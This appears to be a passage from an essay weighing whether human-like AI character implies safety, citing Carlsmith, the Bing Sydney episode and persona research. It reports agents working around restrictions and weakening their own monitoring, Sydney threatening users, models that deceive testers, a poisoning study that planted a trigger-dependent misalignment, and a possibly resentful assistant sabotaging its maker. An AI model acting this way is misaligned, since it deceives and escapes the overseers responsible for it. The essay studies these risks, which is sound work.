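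Carlsmith argues mainly that the danger depends on what people ask of the AI. If an AI is to remake the whole future according to its own values, those values have to be almost exactly right, because it will push any error to an extreme. The values of an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power don't have to be nearly as exact. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats. Image software makes some mistakes that no human would make, so it evidently doesn't recognize cats the way people do, yet it is reliable enough for most purposes. An AI might be guided by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training and departs from it in odd cases. It would be safe as long as the two also matched in the dangerous situations it met.

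The comparison leaves out a difficulty that Carlsmith himself discusses at length. Cat pictures don't search for flaws in the software, but an AI told to make as much money as possible without lying has a reason to find the cases where schmonesty allows what honesty forbids. The more capable it is, the more of them it will find. The comparison also sets aside AI systems that behave well in order to mislead their testers. It is therefore a good answer to the claim that a mind unlike ours must be fatal to us, but a weaker one to the worry that it might be. Carlsmith thinks that relying on smarter-than-human systems to refuse power when their drives are strange might work, but it seems "extremely dangerous" to him.

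If he is right, an AI could lack all the qualities that make someone a good colleague and still be safe to employ, so resemblance to people matters less than both sides tend to assume.

### Anecdotes about AI systems

More than a billion people now use AI, so stories about AI have become as common as stories about clever colleagues. Most are pleasant. For example, someone has asked a chatbot for help every day for a year and found it patient, useful and never sinister.

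The most famous unpleasant story is about the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. The episode was good evidence that a large company could release a chatbot without knowing how it would behave, but poor evidence about what a system would do with real power, since Sydney could do little except write. Its outbursts also read like scenes from a melodrama, which is roughly what one would expect if the persona theory were right.

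Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI treat Sydney as evidence that making AI safe is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of later Sydneys as evidence that it is easy. The rules of probability support him. Suppose someone puts the danger at 20%, sees a one-in-four chance of a serious incident in the coming year, and would raise the estimate to 35% if it happened. The two possible later estimates must average out to the present one:

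0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × x = 20%

x = 15%

A quiet year must therefore lower the estimate to 15%. Someone who would stay at 20% after a quiet year cannot consistently go up to 35% after a bad one. The two changes need not be the same size, though. If the chance of an incident had been 5%, a quiet year would lower the estimate to just over 19%. People who react strongly to rare failures and barely to ordinary good behaviour may therefore be consistent.

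Users' good experiences with a model are also weak evidence of how often it misbehaves, and so are alarming headlines. Suppose a model does something alarming in one conversation out of 100,000. A person who has ten conversations a day for a year has a 96% chance of never seeing it. If the public has 100 million conversations a day, it happens 1,000 times a day, which gives journalists many cases to report. We would therefore expect the same model to produce both contented users and alarming headlines.

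An individual's conversations may also miss the circumstances in which a model goes wrong. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Someone who never mentioned the sea could have used this model for years without seeing the problem, and sincerely recommended it.

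Stories about AI agents are more relevant to loss of control because agents act as well as write. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to keep them safe. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and the number of cases they found depends on how hard they looked. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

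The disclosures still show that agents already in use sometimes get round the limits people set for them, which no story about colleagues could show. They provide less evidence about the agents' motives. Before these incidents, Carlsmith observed that AI systems that misbehaved had mostly been pursuing aims people could recognize, such as finishing the task, and that he had seen no especially worrying case of a system going rogue for an alien purpose. Working around a restriction to get a job done fits that pattern.

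### From present systems to a superintelligence

Evidence that today's assistants resemble people bears on superintelligence only if the resemblance lasts. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory predicted behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as at the start, although post-training had grown a great deal that year. That impression is also an anecdote, from people who know the systems unusually well. They find it plausible that the theory will stay useful, or that it will become much less useful, for example if companies train AI to run factories or work with genetic data, where human characters offer little guidance. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the theory incomplete even for current systems and reliance on it for superintelligence risky.

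Human text also lacks a true account of a superintelligence, though it contains countless descriptions of doctors, teachers and loyal friends. It does include HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a large literature on why AI might kill everyone. A model that used this text to predict how a superintelligence behaves would have mostly bad examples to draw on. Developers can add better ones, and Marks and colleagues cite a study by Tice and others in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training text led to better-behaved assistants. But some of the traits they would like an AI to have, such as being comfortable with being switched off, are rare in people and in fiction.

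An AI that closely resembled people would also pose human dangers. The same researchers warn that an assistant with a human-like character might come to resent its treatment and sabotage the company that made it. The persona theory mainly helps answer whether an AI shares the causes of human behaviour, which is one of the three questions to ask about any comparison. It cannot add to the situations in which humans have been observed, and the decent people whose character an AI might copy never had the chance to take over the world.

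Carlsmith hopes that people can cross this gap in several steps rather than one. AI systems somewhat more capable than today's might follow instructions about as reliably, and people could use them to help make the next generation safe, which would help with the one after that. Much depends on how reliable each step is. If five steps each had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all five did would be about 77%. The steps would probably not be independent, since a flaw that one generation missed in itself could pass to the next, and a model that had learned to please its examiners could not be relied on to examine its successor.
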